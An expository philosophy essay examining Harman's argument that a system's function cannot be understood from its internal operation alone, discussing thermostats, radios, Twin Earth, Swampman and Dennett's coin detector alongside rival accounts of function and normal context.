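# Can a System's Function Be Understood from Its Internal Operation Alone?

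## The question and the ideas it depends on

The function of a machine, an organ or a program is what it is for. An engineer can know how a device works inside, down to the last wire, and still not know its function. Suppose that a sealed box has two internal states, 1 and 2, that it accepts two kinds of input, p and q, and that a complete trace of the wiring yields this table:

| | Input p | Input q |
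|---|---|---|
| State 1 | no output; go to state 2 | output r; stay in state 1 |
| State 2 | output r; go to state 1 | outputs r and p; go to state 1 |

The box may be a drinks machine. The philosopher Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, describes one that takes nickels and dimes and gives out Cokes, with nickels as change. Then p is a nickel, q is a dime, r is a ten-cent Coke, and the machine is in state 2 when it holds five cents towards the next Coke. But the table fits an egg packer just as well. Eggs arrive singly (p) or in twos (q), and the machine sends off boxes of two (r). If it already holds one egg and two more arrive, it sends off a box and returns the odd egg. Someone who has only the table has no reason to choose one reading over the other. A real box would offer more clues, such as a slot exactly as wide as a nickel, and part of the dispute is how much can be inferred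 from such clues.

The dispute is over whether someone who knows how a system operates internally, but nothing about its surroundings, can understand its function. The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman answered no in his essay collection *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999). He applied this answer to cars and radio receivers as well as to eyes and brains. He also held that what a system's states represent depends on a context that the interpreter takes as normal.

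### Fixing, understanding and inferring

Harman's answer can mean three things. The *fixing claim* is that internal operation does not determine what a system is for, so two systems could be alike in every internal respect and still have different functions. The *understanding claim* is that a person can know the whole internal operation without understanding the function. The *inference claim* is that nobody, however patient or clever, can work out the function from the internal operation.

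One of these claims can be true while another is false. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but millions of people know the rules without knowing the answer. Similarly, a system's internal operation might settle its function even if someone who knew the operation had failed to grasp the function. The understanding claim could therefore be true even if the fixing claim were false. Conversely, the shape of a fossil tooth does not fix what its owner ate, yet a palaeontologist who has handled many teeth can infer the diet with a good chance of being right. In that case the analogue of the fixing claim is true, but the analogue of the inference claim is false if that claim is about reliable guessing.

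If one structure is compatible with two functions, nobody can deduce the function from the structure with certainty, and to that extent the fixing claim implies the inference claim. But the palaeontologist who examines the tooth also uses what she knows about other animals and their diets, which is knowledge of surroundings. A fair test of the inference claim therefore has to specify what the investigator knew beforehand, and a success that relies heavily on such knowledge is weaker evidence against Harman than it first seems.

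Harman asserted all three claims, in different places and without naming them separately. His remarks about cars concern understanding. He makes the fixing claim when he writes that nothing in a radio receiver's internal operation determines which currents are proper and which are leaks. He makes a strong form of the inference claim in an essay on meaning, where he says that observers could never even guess at the content of a creature's concepts without considering how its mental states connect with the outside world. He adds that "the point is not merely one of evidence", since those connections give the concepts their content. So he saw the difference between the evidence for a function and the facts that constitute it. Refuting the inference claim would show that Harman overstated his case, but it would not refute the fixing claim.

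### Function, behaviour and side effect

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and gives off heat. All three are part of its behaviour, but only pumping is its function; the noise and heat are side effects. Harman defines a heart as an organ that pumps a creature's blood, whatever its shape or material. A function also has a standard of success that mere behaviour lacks. A heart that stops pumping has failed, which Harman calls "misfunction", but a heart that beat silently would not have failed. A complete list of what a heart does would include both the pumping and the thumping without showing which is the function, so something besides the list has to determine that. Philosophers have two main accounts of what that is.

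Robert Cummins gave one account of function in his 1975 paper "Functional Analysis". On his account, an investigator starts with a capacity of the whole system and explains it by the simpler capacities of the parts and how they fit together. A part's function, called its *causal-role function*, is what it contributes to the capacity being explained. Block illustrates the method with a factory that produces refrigerators. The explanation appeals to what each assembly line, worker and machine can do and to how the factory organises them. A welder's function in that explanation is to join panels. The welder also uses up oxygen, but this doesn't help explain how refrigerators get made.

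The other account defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is Z when the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. His formula covers both design and evolution. Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in a 1991 paper, developed the idea for biology, where the relevant "because" is a history of natural selection. Hearts exist today because pumping blood, unlike making a thumping sound, helped the ancestors of present animals survive and breed. Pumping is therefore the heart's *selected-effect function*. Even a malformed heart that has never pumped has this function, because it belongs to a lineage that natural selection preserved for pumping.

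The same effect can have a function on one account and none on the other. A doctor listens to a heart to detect a faulty valve. If the capacity under study is the clinic's ability to diagnose valve disease, the heart's noise contributes to it and so has a causal-role function. The noise has no selected-effect function, since no animal inherited a heart because of what doctors could hear. The accounts also differ over the fixing claim. On the selected-effect account, the claim follows directly, because selection history is not part of a system's present operation. If an exact copy of a heart formed by accident, it would pump but have no function. On the causal-role account, the claim is less clear-cut. Once somebody has named the capacity, the parts' contributions to it may well be internal facts, but the internal facts don't settle which capacity to name.

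Harman did not choose between these accounts, and the bibliography of his 1999 book contains none of the four works. He writes that a radio receiver "is designed to" pick up signals and that certain parts are there in order to do certain jobs, which is close to Wright's account. But he also reports with approval Jonathan Bennett's account, in which a system has a goal if its present laws are such that it does what it can to secure that goal. Bennett's account requires no history. Harman's arguments may depend on a particular account of function, but he does not supply one.

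### Functionalism about the mind

Harman developed his view in a debate about minds. Functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it, is the doctrine that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, not because of its internal constitution. Pain might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role, but a creature in which something else played it would also be in pain. Block shows how to write such a definition without mental words, using a deliberately ridiculous theory in which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow wrinkling. He replaces "pain" and "worry" with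 variables. A person is then in pain if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes both x₂ and loud noises, x₂ causes brow wrinkling, and the person is in x₁. Only the words for inputs and outputs now connect the definition to the world.

### Narrow and wide descriptions

For Harman, a narrow explanation appeals only to a creature's internal states, while a wide one also appeals to an actual or possible environment. Whether a theory is narrow or wide depends on how it names its inputs and outputs. Calling an input a "pin prick" refers to something in the environment, while calling it "activity in such-and-such a nerve" refers only to something internal. The table for the box at the start of this section is a narrow description. It is an *uninterpreted program*, which specifies which states lead to which without assigning any of them a meaning or a job.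 "Drinks machine that sells Cokes at ten cents" is a wide description. The environment can be merely possible, because a drinks machine in a warehouse is still a drinks machine even though it has no customers. In the longer version of his essay on meaning, Harman extended the environment to include things in the past and the future.

The line between a system's inside and outside is open to dispute. Harman argued that there is no natural border, and asked whether the inside should end at the skin, the nerve ends, the brain or the central part of the brain. A manufactured box has a casing to mark the boundary, but for an animal the investigator has to choose one and say which signals cross it.

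Philosophers also use "narrow" and "wide" in a slightly different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) describes narrow content as what a thought is about, insofar as this does not depend on the thinker's environment, and notes that its existence is controversial. A person can doubt that narrow content exists and still accept narrow descriptions, as Harman did. He denied only that a true internal description is enough. A wide description of what a scientist wants to explain also leaves open how to describe the states that explain it. Egan argues in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* that psychologists can describe the first widely and the second narrowly. Defenders of the narrow view often accept *methodological solipsism*, the policy of explaining psychological states without presupposing anything outside the subject.

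### The order of Harman's texts

Harman held his position before he named it. By his own later account, he endorsed in his book *Thought* (1973) Daniel Dennett's 1969 claim that an animal has thoughts about food only if perceiving food can, under certain conditions, lead it to act appropriately, by eating. He also remarked in the book that anyone who attributes psychological states refers implicitly to a "normal case", and he extended the point to a radar device for aiming guns at aircraft. "Conceptual Role Semantics" (1982) is about meaning, and its thesis is that concepts get their content from their role in perception, reasoning and action.

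Commenting on Harman's 1982 paper that same year, Barry Loewer read its references to the outside world as a revision of an earlier, purely internal theory. Harman expanded the paper for a 1987 collection and retitled it *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, which made the outward-looking reading explicit. In the opening of Harman (1987), reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he rejects Loewer's history. He says the theory came out of a behaviourism that already referred to the environment, and cites *Thought* as an example. He put "nonsolipsistic" in brackets because he considered the word redundant. Harman has a stake in this account of his own theory, but the radar example supports him, since it is hard to describe a gun-aiming device without mentioning aeroplanes.

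Harman's short essay "Wide Functionalism" (1988) contains the example for which he is most often cited, a thermostat whose program makes no sense until someone explains what it controls. The phrase "wide functionalism" had already appeared in the title of Patricia Kitcher's *Narrow taxonomy and wide functionalism* (1985), though someone may have used it even earlier in the body of a paper. Kitcher defended computational psychology against Stephen Stich, Jerry Fodor and Block, who each thought that it placed conflicting demands on its own concepts. She replied that they were holding psychology to standards of classification that other sciences routinely set aside.

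The 1999 volume reprints both essays, and most people now read them there. Harman says in its introduction that he edited them substantially, cutting repetition, removing some errors and "tinkering with wording". The 1999 text is therefore good evidence of his settled view but weaker evidence of his exact words in 1982 or 1988.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

An imagined case like the drinks machine and the egg packer bears most directly on the fixing claim. If one internal operation can serve two functions, the operation does not fix the function, and we can see this without building anything. Such cases are a poor guide to what an observer could infer, because whoever invents the case also decides how little evidence the observer has. Mathematical proofs can improve on them by showing whether a precisely defined kind of structure has one interpretation or many, and which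 added constraints reduce the number. These results apply to real systems to the extent that the systems meet the definitions.

Experiments are most useful for testing the inference claim. Researchers can take a machine whose purpose they already know, give its complete internal record to an investigator or a method of analysis, and compare the answer with the truth. Failure is evidence against that method, though a better one might still succeed. If the answer is right, it refutes the claim that nobody can infer the purpose this way, provided that no knowledge of the purpose leaked into the analysis. Studies of old artefacts and unidentified programs lack this control, but the people who did them really didn't know the purpose, and the record of how they reached an answer can show whether the decisive clue came from inside the object or outside it. Solved cases are more likely to be published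 than abandoned ones, which makes inference look easier than it is.

Brains have no designer, so scientists can't check a proposed function for a group of neurons against what a designer intended. Brain research can still bear on the understanding claim by showing whether an account of the neurons improves when scientists add what the animal was doing and what was in front of it. Experimenters have more freedom with a trained AI system. They can read every internal value, hold the trained network fixed while changing only its surroundings, and see whether the process that gave the right result in one setting gives the wrong one in another. Whether the second result is a malfunction, or the system correctly doing something its makers didn't intend, depends on which of the two accounts of function the experimenter accepts.

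## Harman's argument from the uninterpreted program

Harman's own example, in "Wide Functionalism" (as reprinted in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*), is even smaller than the drinks machine. It is a program with three possible input states, A, B and C. A leads to output X, C leads to output Y, and B has no effect. Harman asks whether the reader understands what is going on, and answers no. He then explains that the system is a thermostatically controlled air-conditioner. A normally results from a temperature above 72 degrees Fahrenheit, B from one between 68 and 72, and C from one below 68. Output X turns the air-conditioner on or leaves it on, and output Y turns it off or leaves it off.

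Suppose that the air-conditioner is off at the start and the room passes through five temperatures:

| Room temperature (°F) | Input | Output | Air-conditioner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B | none | off |
| 74 | A | X | on |
| 70 | B | none | on |
| 66 | C | Y | off |
| 70 | B | none | off |

The room is at 70 degrees three times, and each time the input is B, which leaves the air-conditioner as it was. The machine is off the first time because it has had no command yet. It is on the second time because the reading of 74 had started it, and off the third time because the reading of 66 had stopped it. The memory of these events is in the air-conditioner rather than in Harman's three rules, because its switch stays where the last X or Y put it.

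Someone who had only the three rules would know that B does nothing, but not why B is there. Once she knows the temperatures, she can see a good reason for it. The four-degree gap keeps the machine from starting and stopping every few minutes, as it would if a single threshold at 70 degrees controlled both and the room hovered around 70.

### One program, three devices

The same rules would also work for other machines. The next table gives two examples, a heater and a tank drain, which do not come from Harman's essay.

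| | Air-conditioner (Harman) | Heater | Tank drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | air above 72 °F | air below 68 °F | water above the upper mark |
| B | air from 68 to 72 °F | air from 68 to 72 °F | water between the marks |
| C | air below 68 °F | air above 72 °F | water below the lower mark |
| X | start cooling | start heating | open the drain |
| Y | stop cooling | stop heating | close the drain |

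Heat causes A in the air-conditioner, cold causes A in the heater, and temperature does not affect whether A occurs in the tank. Yet the sequence B, A, B, C, B produces the same outputs in all three, so an observer who saw only the letters could not tell the three runs apart.

Harman gives only the first reading. He relies on his readers to agree that they didn't understand the program before he explained it. The rival readings give them a reason to agree, because they show that readers still had something to find out. Dennett (1981) made this point with a thermostat in *True Believers*, seven years before "Wide Functionalism" appeared. He observed that the same control mechanism, attached to different input and output devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

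Dennett also thought that such substitutions become harder as a system becomes more complex. He imagines a thermostat with an eye that recognises huddled, shivering people and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. He gives it enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and has it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device less suitable for controlling anything except the temperature of a room. Eventually, he writes, only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

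If Dennett is right, the bare thermostat is an unusually easy case for Harman, and a human brain would be much harder. Dennett's "never in principle" does not undermine the fixing claim. His view is a bigger problem for the inference claim, since an observer with a rich enough program might be able to think of only one environment in which it would work, although she would still need to know something about environments to think of it.

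### Cars, edges and radios

The letters in Harman's program hide what the thermostat is made of as well as the room. A real thermostat might contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, which would be a strong hint about its function. A defender of narrow descriptions could therefore object that Harman's internal description is uninformative because he reduced it to five letters. His other examples partly answer this objection, because readers can imagine the insides of a car or a radio in as much detail as they like.

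Harman took the car example from Jerry Fodor, who compared psychological explanation to automotive explanation in 1968 and argued in 1980 that psychology should be narrow. Some parts of a car, such as the valve lifter and the carburettor, have what Harman calls a relatively internal function. Others have a function in relation to things outside the car, such as the brakes, which stop it, and the speedometer, which shows the driver its speed. He sees the same division in psychology, where pain has a more internal function than the detection of edges. He therefore accepts that not every part has an outward-facing function, but he claims that nobody understands what a car is, or how it functions, without knowing that cars carry people along roads and that drivers press one pedal to go and another to stop.

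A mechanic who had never heard of roads could still trace how the brake pedal presses a pad against a disc, and discover that this slows the wheels and heats the disc. But she couldn't tell from the mechanism that the slowing is the purpose and the heat is a by-product. The car need not be on a road for her to learn this. Harman accepts that engineers can test cars in a laboratory, but says they understand the tests by imagining the car in use. He extends the point to a brain in a vat.

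His example from perception concerns groups of neurons in the eye that scientists call edge detectors. Surfaces that face different ways reflect light to the eye differently, so brightness often changes where two of them meet. A physiologist could leave out the surfaces and report only that certain neurons fire when neighbouring receptors are unequally active. This would be true, and she could use it to predict the firing. But to explain why anyone should call the neurons edge detectors, or what use an animal has for them, she has to mention edges, which are outside the eye.

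Harman says that to understand a radio receiver, a person has to know how currents flow through it and also that it picks up signals from a transmitter and converts them into sounds for listeners. Some parts tune in to one frequency, another recovers the message from the carrier signal, and others screen out stations on nearby frequencies or interference from aeroplanes. The comparison between people and radios came from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who suggested in 1968 that biology and psychology are more like applied engineering than like basic physics.

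Many currents flow in a receiver, but only some contribute to its job. The others are leaks, and if something goes wrong there may be a short circuit. According to Harman, nothing about the receiver's internal operation, narrowly conceived, determines these distinctions. Elementary electronics makes this plausible. A current through damp insulation follows the same laws as a current through a resistor the designer installed, and a short circuit and a closed switch are both paths of very low resistance. An engineer could measure every current in the receiver, and the measurements alone would not show which ones were leaks.

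Harman thinks psychologists are in the same position. They need to identify certain parts of a creature as organs of perception and to treat a hallucination as some sort of misfunction. He argues that they can do neither if they consider only what happens inside the creature.

### The weaker and the stronger conclusion

Harman draws two conclusions from these cases, one much stronger than the other. His reasoning can be set out in eight steps, of which he leaves the third unstated:

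1. To understand how a system functions, a person must know what its states and parts contribute to the job that the system does.
2. An uninterpreted program specifies only which states lead to which.
3. One such program can run an air-conditioner, a heater or a tank drain.
4. So a person who knows only the program doesn't know what job the system does, and doesn't understand how it functions.
5. Psychologists want to understand how people and other animals function. A narrow account may therefore be true, but it is insufficient for psychology.
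6. To treat something as a functional system at all, an investigator must distinguish working parts from irrelevant ones, and proper functioning from misfunction.
7. Nothing in the internal operation, narrowly described, settles these distinctions.
8. So a functionalism that considers only internal operation cannot identify any functions, and is incoherent.

The thermostat, the car and the edge detectors support the weaker conclusion, in step 5, that the narrow story exists but is insufficient. Only the radio directly supports the stronger conclusion in step 8, which Harman expresses by calling purely narrow functionalism "methodologically incoherent".

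Harman says that he doesn't deny the existence of a narrow story, but a few paragraphs later he calls narrow functionalism "not an intelligible option". He reconciles the two claims at the end of the essay by rejecting only a narrow functionalism that stands on its own. A psychologist can still form a notion of narrow function by starting with the wide one and abstracting from it.

A real thermostat may click when it switches, and its wires warm up slightly. Neither effect appears among A, B, C, X and Y, because whoever wrote the program knew what the device was for and could decide that these effects didn't matter. If the radio argument is right, the program is a wide description with its labels removed, and so was never a purely internal account.

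The significance of the weaker conclusion depends on the first step, which makes knowing a system's job part of what it means to understand the system. A critic could reply that being able to predict everything a device will do is enough to understand it, and that a complete internal account would make this possible. Harman would have to say that the critic understands how the device behaves but not how it functions. This distinction is reasonable, but the thermostat example illustrates it without proving it. The critic's position is harder to defend if the critic also claims to be able to repair the device, because a repair presupposes that some ways of working are right and others wrong.

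The stronger conclusion depends on step 7, for which Harman offers little support beyond the radio example. An opponent might propose identifying the working currents internally, as those that vary with the signal at the aerial and affect the loudspeaker. This test would sort many currents correctly without mentioning a broadcaster or a listener. But a leak can also carry some of the signal, and the engineer has to know beforehand that the aerial and the loudspeaker are the relevant input and output. The set also turns electricity into heat, and if she took heat as its output, the leaks would count as working currents. The test's failure favours Harman but doesn't prove that every internal test must fail.

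Some philosophers of computation accept that misfunction needs a wide standard but still describe the computation itself narrowly. Tucker's *How to Explain Miscomputation* defines miscomputation as computing in a way that the system shouldn't. It treats what the system does compute as narrow and what it should compute as wide. Suppose that corrosion makes Harman's thermostat respond to A with Y, so that the air-conditioner shuts down in the heat. The rule "A leads to Y" now correctly describes the corroded device, whatever surrounds it. The surroundings matter only for judging that the rule is a fault. On this view, Harman is right about misfunction, but a narrow theorist can still describe what the system is actually doing, which is more than Harman allows.

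Tucker's separation also helps with a difficulty that Fresco and Shagrir raise in *The Challenge of Miscomputation* for anyone who defines computing by a norm. If the norm is to compute one specific function, the corroded thermostat fails to meet it, and so doesn't compute at all. If the norm is to compute some function or other, the thermostat meets it and makes no error. Either way, it doesn't miscompute. Tucker's account allows a device to compute without meeting the norm, so Tucker can say that the thermostat miscomputes.

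Fresco, Artiga and Wolf are closer to Harman's stronger conclusion. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, they argue that no actual computation exists outside a functional context, and that identifying a computation sometimes requires appealing to functions that involve the outside world. So they disagree with Tucker about whether an investigator needs the wide view to say what a device computes, or only to say whether it computes correctly. Harman's leaky radio example doesn't settle this, because he uses it to argue for both conclusions at once.

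### Connections without a purpose

Harman explains the program by telling the reader that warm air produces the input A and that the output X starts a cooling machine. He also calls the system an air-conditioner, which tells the reader what it is for. He doesn't consider whether the connections alone would have been enough to explain the program.

Knowing only what produces the inputs, or only what the outputs do, would not be enough to identify the system's function. If an engineer knows that warm air produces A but doesn't know what X does, X might start a cooler, open the vents of a greenhouse or ring an alarm. If she knows that X starts a cooler but doesn't know what produces A, the signal might come from a clock.

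If she knows both what produces A and what X does, she can work out that X tends to remove the condition that produced A, which she couldn't learn from either fact alone. Warm air starts the cooler, the cooler lowers the temperature, and eventually the cold air produces C. This loop runs through the room, so it doesn't appear in the three rules. Harman describes a similar loop in drawing a picture, where what a person draws next depends on seeing what they have already drawn. Once the engineer has found the thermostat's loop, she can predict that it will stop the room from getting much hotter than 72 degrees, and it would be unreasonable for her not to guess that this is its purpose. In this example, the connections supply most of the understanding that Harman says is missing.

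The causes of A, B and C and the effects of X and Y do not settle the function on every account of what a function is. Imagine two identical air-conditioners, one in an office and the other in a hut on a humid island with no fresh water. The hut's owner bought hers for the water that drips from the cold coils. If the drip tray cracks in both machines and the water drains away, the office machine still does its job, but the one in the hut has failed, although the hut is as cool as ever. Yet the same temperatures produce A, B and C in both machines, and X and Y have the same effects.

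A longer list of connections would include the owner's drinking, but it wouldn't show which connections were incidental. An office worker may have been watering a plant from the other tray, and the list would include that too, without showing that the plant was incidental and the drinking was not. This is the same problem as telling a working current from a leak, but outside the machine.

On Bennett's account, which appeals only to a system's present laws, the connections do determine a goal. A system registers the need for an action if it enters a state because its goal requires that action, and the state leads it to act. State A qualifies, since it arises when the room needs cooling and leads to cooling. The machine in the hut works the same way and would do nothing about an empty drip tray, so on Bennett's account its goal is cool air, whatever its owner wants. On Wright's formula, its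 goal is water, because the water is the reason the machine is in the hut. Both accounts support Harman's claim that a narrow description is insufficient, but they disagree about whether a description of the connections would be sufficient.

Even Bennett's account needs something more to explain mistakes, and so does Harman's description of the thermostat. Harman writes that A is "normally" the result of a temperature above 72 degrees. But a lit match held under the sensor in a 60-degree room will also produce A. If we only listed the causes of A, the list would include both the match and a hot afternoon, and neither would count as an error. The word "normally" is what distinguishes the two cases. An engineer could therefore learn from the connections alone how the device regulates a room, but she would need a standard of normality to say that it had gone wrong.

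## What makes a context the normal one

An engineer needs a standard of what is normal to say that a thermostat has gone wrong, and Harman thinks we also rely on such a standard when we describe what a state represents. If a dog swallows a wax sausage, we can say that it mistook the wax for food only because we are thinking of the normal case, in which the dog sees meat and eats it. Harman concludes that a concept gets its content from its role "in some normal context". He applies this to machines, brains and whole people, but he doesn't define "normal", so readers have to work out what he means from his examples.

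### A radar aimer and a brain in a vat

Harman's radar aimer is a device for shooting down aircraft. It uses radar waves reflected from a plane to work out where the plane is and where it will be, then aims and fires the guns. Harman says that the device represents the plane's present and future positions even if the guns miss, because we know how it operates when all goes well. When it is tested on a laboratory bench with no radar or guns attached, it still represents enemy planes, because the testers envisage it as connected in the right way. But given another conception of its normal context, he writes, "we could not describe the device as representing planes at all".

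Harman doesn't describe such a context, but ornithologists could use an identical box to turn a camera towards flocks of migrating geese. The state that stood for a bomber would then stand for a flock. If the two boxes lay side by side on a bench with nothing plugged into either, they would be alike both inside and in their present surroundings.

Harman's wording leaves open whether the testers' thoughts make the box represent planes or only explain how the testers understand it. The word "envisage" suggests the former. But the anti-aircraft box is still an anti-aircraft box after the testers go home, and a tester who confused the two boxes would be wrong about which was which, whatever she imagined.

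Harman treats a brain in a vat the same way. Suppose a machine feeds the brain exactly the signals that a man's brain receives from his nerves while he looks at a tree. Harman says we understand what is happening in the brain in the vat by picturing it as part of a person in the relevant environment, because we understand hallucination by comparison with ordinary seeing. Picturing it this way is easy if surgeons recently removed the brain from an adult. But if the brain grew in the vat, it never belonged to a person, and the machine's signals are all it has ever received. Someone could then argue that the vat is its normal context.

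### Twin Earth and the traveller who stays

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where some people speak English and almost everything is as it is here. However, the liquid in its lakes and seas, though indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out the argument that Putnam built on this story in 1975. Oscar lives on Earth, and his internal duplicate Toscar lives on Twin Earth. Each points to a glass and says "That is water". Oscar's remark is true only if the glass holds H₂O, and Toscar's only if it holds XYZ, because each man's word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff his community calls "water". Putnam argued that this was already true in 1750, before chemists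 on either planet had discovered what their liquid was made of. (A human body is mostly water, so Toscar couldn't be an exact duplicate, but philosophers usually ignore this because the argument works as well with other substances.) Putnam's conclusion was about words. Colin McGinn suggested in 1977 that it applied to thoughts too, and Tyler Burge argued for this in detail in 1979.

Some philosophers take these duplicates as a reason to keep psychology narrow, but Harman uses them to support his claim about normal contexts. He argues that Oscar's and Toscar's thoughts differ in more than where they occur, unlike those of two people in different towns who both think "It's raining here". In his example, an Earthling travels to Twin Earth, lands on an ocean of XYZ and comes to believe that there is water everywhere. According to Harman, this belief is false because the traveller's concept is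 still a concept of H₂O, while a local sailor on the same ocean has a true belief about XYZ. Since both are now in the same surroundings, those surroundings can't explain the difference. Harman explains it by saying that the traveller's normal context is still Earth.

If the traveller stays, Twin Earth eventually becomes the normal context, and the traveller's "water" thoughts come to be about XYZ. Harman admits that any date for this change would be somewhat arbitrary, and that for a time an interpreter could describe a thought as being about water or about XYZ "with equal justice". The traveller would not notice the change and would go on using the word as before.

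Harman sees a similar change in people who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down. At first they reach up for things that are low. Later they reach correctly out of habit, and some have reported that the world tends to look the right way up again. Harman thinks this happens because wearing the lenses has become part of the normal context in which their visual concepts function. The reports fit his view, but they also fit the view that the brain has adjusted its internal connections. Unlike the traveller, a person who learns to reach differently has changed internally.

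### A person formed by chance

Harman then imagines a person assembled in outer space by random quantum events. A passing spaceship rescues this person, who speaks something that sounds very much like English. The person happens to be a duplicate of you, and therefore also of your counterpart on Twin Earth. The person's thoughts about "water" are about H₂O if we take Earth as the normal background, and about XYZ if we take Twin Earth. Harman says the choice is "quite arbitrary".

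Donald Davidson tells a similar story in his essay "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. By coincidence, the tree turns into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson insists that Swampman can't recognise anybody, because it has never met anybody. It can't mean anything by "house", because it didn't learn the sound in a setting that would give it a meaning. Davidson doesn't see how it could have any thoughts.

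Harman and Davidson agree that the internal state of such a creature doesn't settle what it is thinking about, but they disagree about whether a creature with no past has thoughts at all. Harman assumes that the rescued person does, and leaves open only what those thoughts are about. Davidson denies that Swampman has any. Their disagreement shrinks as time passes. Davidson adds in a footnote that an accidentally created object could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history. Harman's example of the traveller suggests that the rescued person would also acquire a normal context by settling somewhere. After the person had spent ten years on Earth, both would presumably say that the person was thinking about H₂O.

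Davidson doesn't claim originality, and credits Stephen Stich with a very similar example in a 1978 paper. Harman's version appears in the 1999 volume, which he reworked from his 1982 and 1987 papers, so we can't tell from the volume alone whether he had the case before Davidson did.

Philosophers have objected both to Davidson's verdict and to his story. The paper *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls people "Swampman intuitionists" if they think that a randomly formed duplicate would have contentful states from the start. The article *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the thought experiment itself fails because Davidson ignores one of its defining features, namely that Swampman comes into being suddenly and in a different place from the original. This objection is less serious for Harman, who puts his person in empty space, far from the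 original, and never claims that the substitution would go unnoticed.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, offers a more ordinary case, a detector in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. He calls it a two-bitser, after the slang for 25 cents. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state that Dennett labels Q. Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, also put it into Q, and in those cases it has made a mistake. Suppose someone then ships the detector to Panama, which Dennett calls "the poor man's Twin-Earth". The quarter-balboas that American mints struck for Panama between 1966 and 1984 match US quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and material, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. When the detector accepts its first quarter-balboa, the question is whether it has recognised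 the coin correctly or mistaken it for a quarter.

The answer depends on what makes a context normal, and there are at least five possible criteria. In the table, the detector has reached Panama by mistake, and the chance-formed person has just come aboard the spaceship.

| What fixes the normal context | The first Panamanian coin | The person's thoughts about "water" |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | a mistake, however long the detector stays | about nothing, since the person had no designer |
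| Selection history | not a correct recognition until someone picks the detector for its new job | about nothing, since the person has no ancestors |
| Statistical frequency | a mistake or not, depending on the period counted | undecided until the person has lived somewhere |
| Present contribution to upkeep | correct if the coin helps to keep the machine in business | undecided between H₂O and XYZ |
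| The interpreter's choice | either | either |

Dennett attributes the detector's function to an intention shared by its designers, builders, owners and users, but in Panama these people no longer want the same thing. The designers' intention seems the obvious standard for a machine. If it always prevailed, though, a detector that had sold drinks for quarter-balboas for twenty years would have been making mistakes almost the whole time, even though its owner would have no reason to get it repaired.

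People have no designer in the ordinary sense, but Dennett argues that they have something close to one. He imagines someone who builds a robot to protect her body while she hibernates until the year 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots, so it will take up projects she never foresaw. Philosophers such as Fodor and John Searle hold that a machine's states have only the meaning people give them, while human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett replies that if the robot's goals are merely borrowed from its builder, then ours are borrowed too, because natural selection shaped us as machines for preserving genes. Harman applies the same standard to the radar aimer and the traveller, which puts him nearer to Dennett than to Fodor on this point.

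Dennett's argument replaces the designer with a history of selection. He agrees with Millikan, who based functions on such histories, that the detector's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa in Panama is correct if the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise there chose it because it accepts those coins. If the detector arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones become correct once someone notices its usefulness and starts using it. Someone who relied more strictly on history could say that the detector keeps its old function until then, so the first acceptance is a mistake.

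A living thing's history of selection doesn't settle how to describe what was selected. Dennett discusses a frog that swallows a lead pellet. The signal from its eye is wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means "small dark thing moving", in which case any mistake comes later, in the brain. The frog's ancestors ate flies by snapping at small dark moving things, so their success fits both descriptions. Dennett accepts that when the evidence supports two such interpretations equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

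On Davidson's account, Swampman lacks a different kind of history, the individual's own history of learning words among the things they stand for. A newborn baby has ancestors but has learned no words, whereas Swampman lacks both ancestors and a history of learning words.

Statistical frequency is a less objective standard than it looks, because someone has to decide what to count. Dennett's detector has counted 1,435,792 coins in ten years, or nearly 400 a day. If the normal coin is the most common one over the detector's whole working life, the detector will need another ten years in Panama at that rate before it is right to accept quarter-balboas. If only the last month counts, it will need a few weeks. Anyone who identifies a trained AI model's usual setting by counting cases has to make a similar decision. Frequency can also make failures count as successes. If cheats fed the machine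 more slugs than quarters, slugs would become the normal input and the detector would be right to accept them. Dennett expects the owners to treat this as a failure and install a better detector.

A fourth standard appeals to what a part does now to keep the whole system going. A heart pumps blood to the body's tissues, including its own muscle, so its pumping helps to explain why it is still there. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a related condition, that content depends on structures whose continued presence has the kind of cause that gives them a function. Swampman could meet such a condition. A minute after the lightning, its heart is still working partly because it was pumping half a minute earlier.

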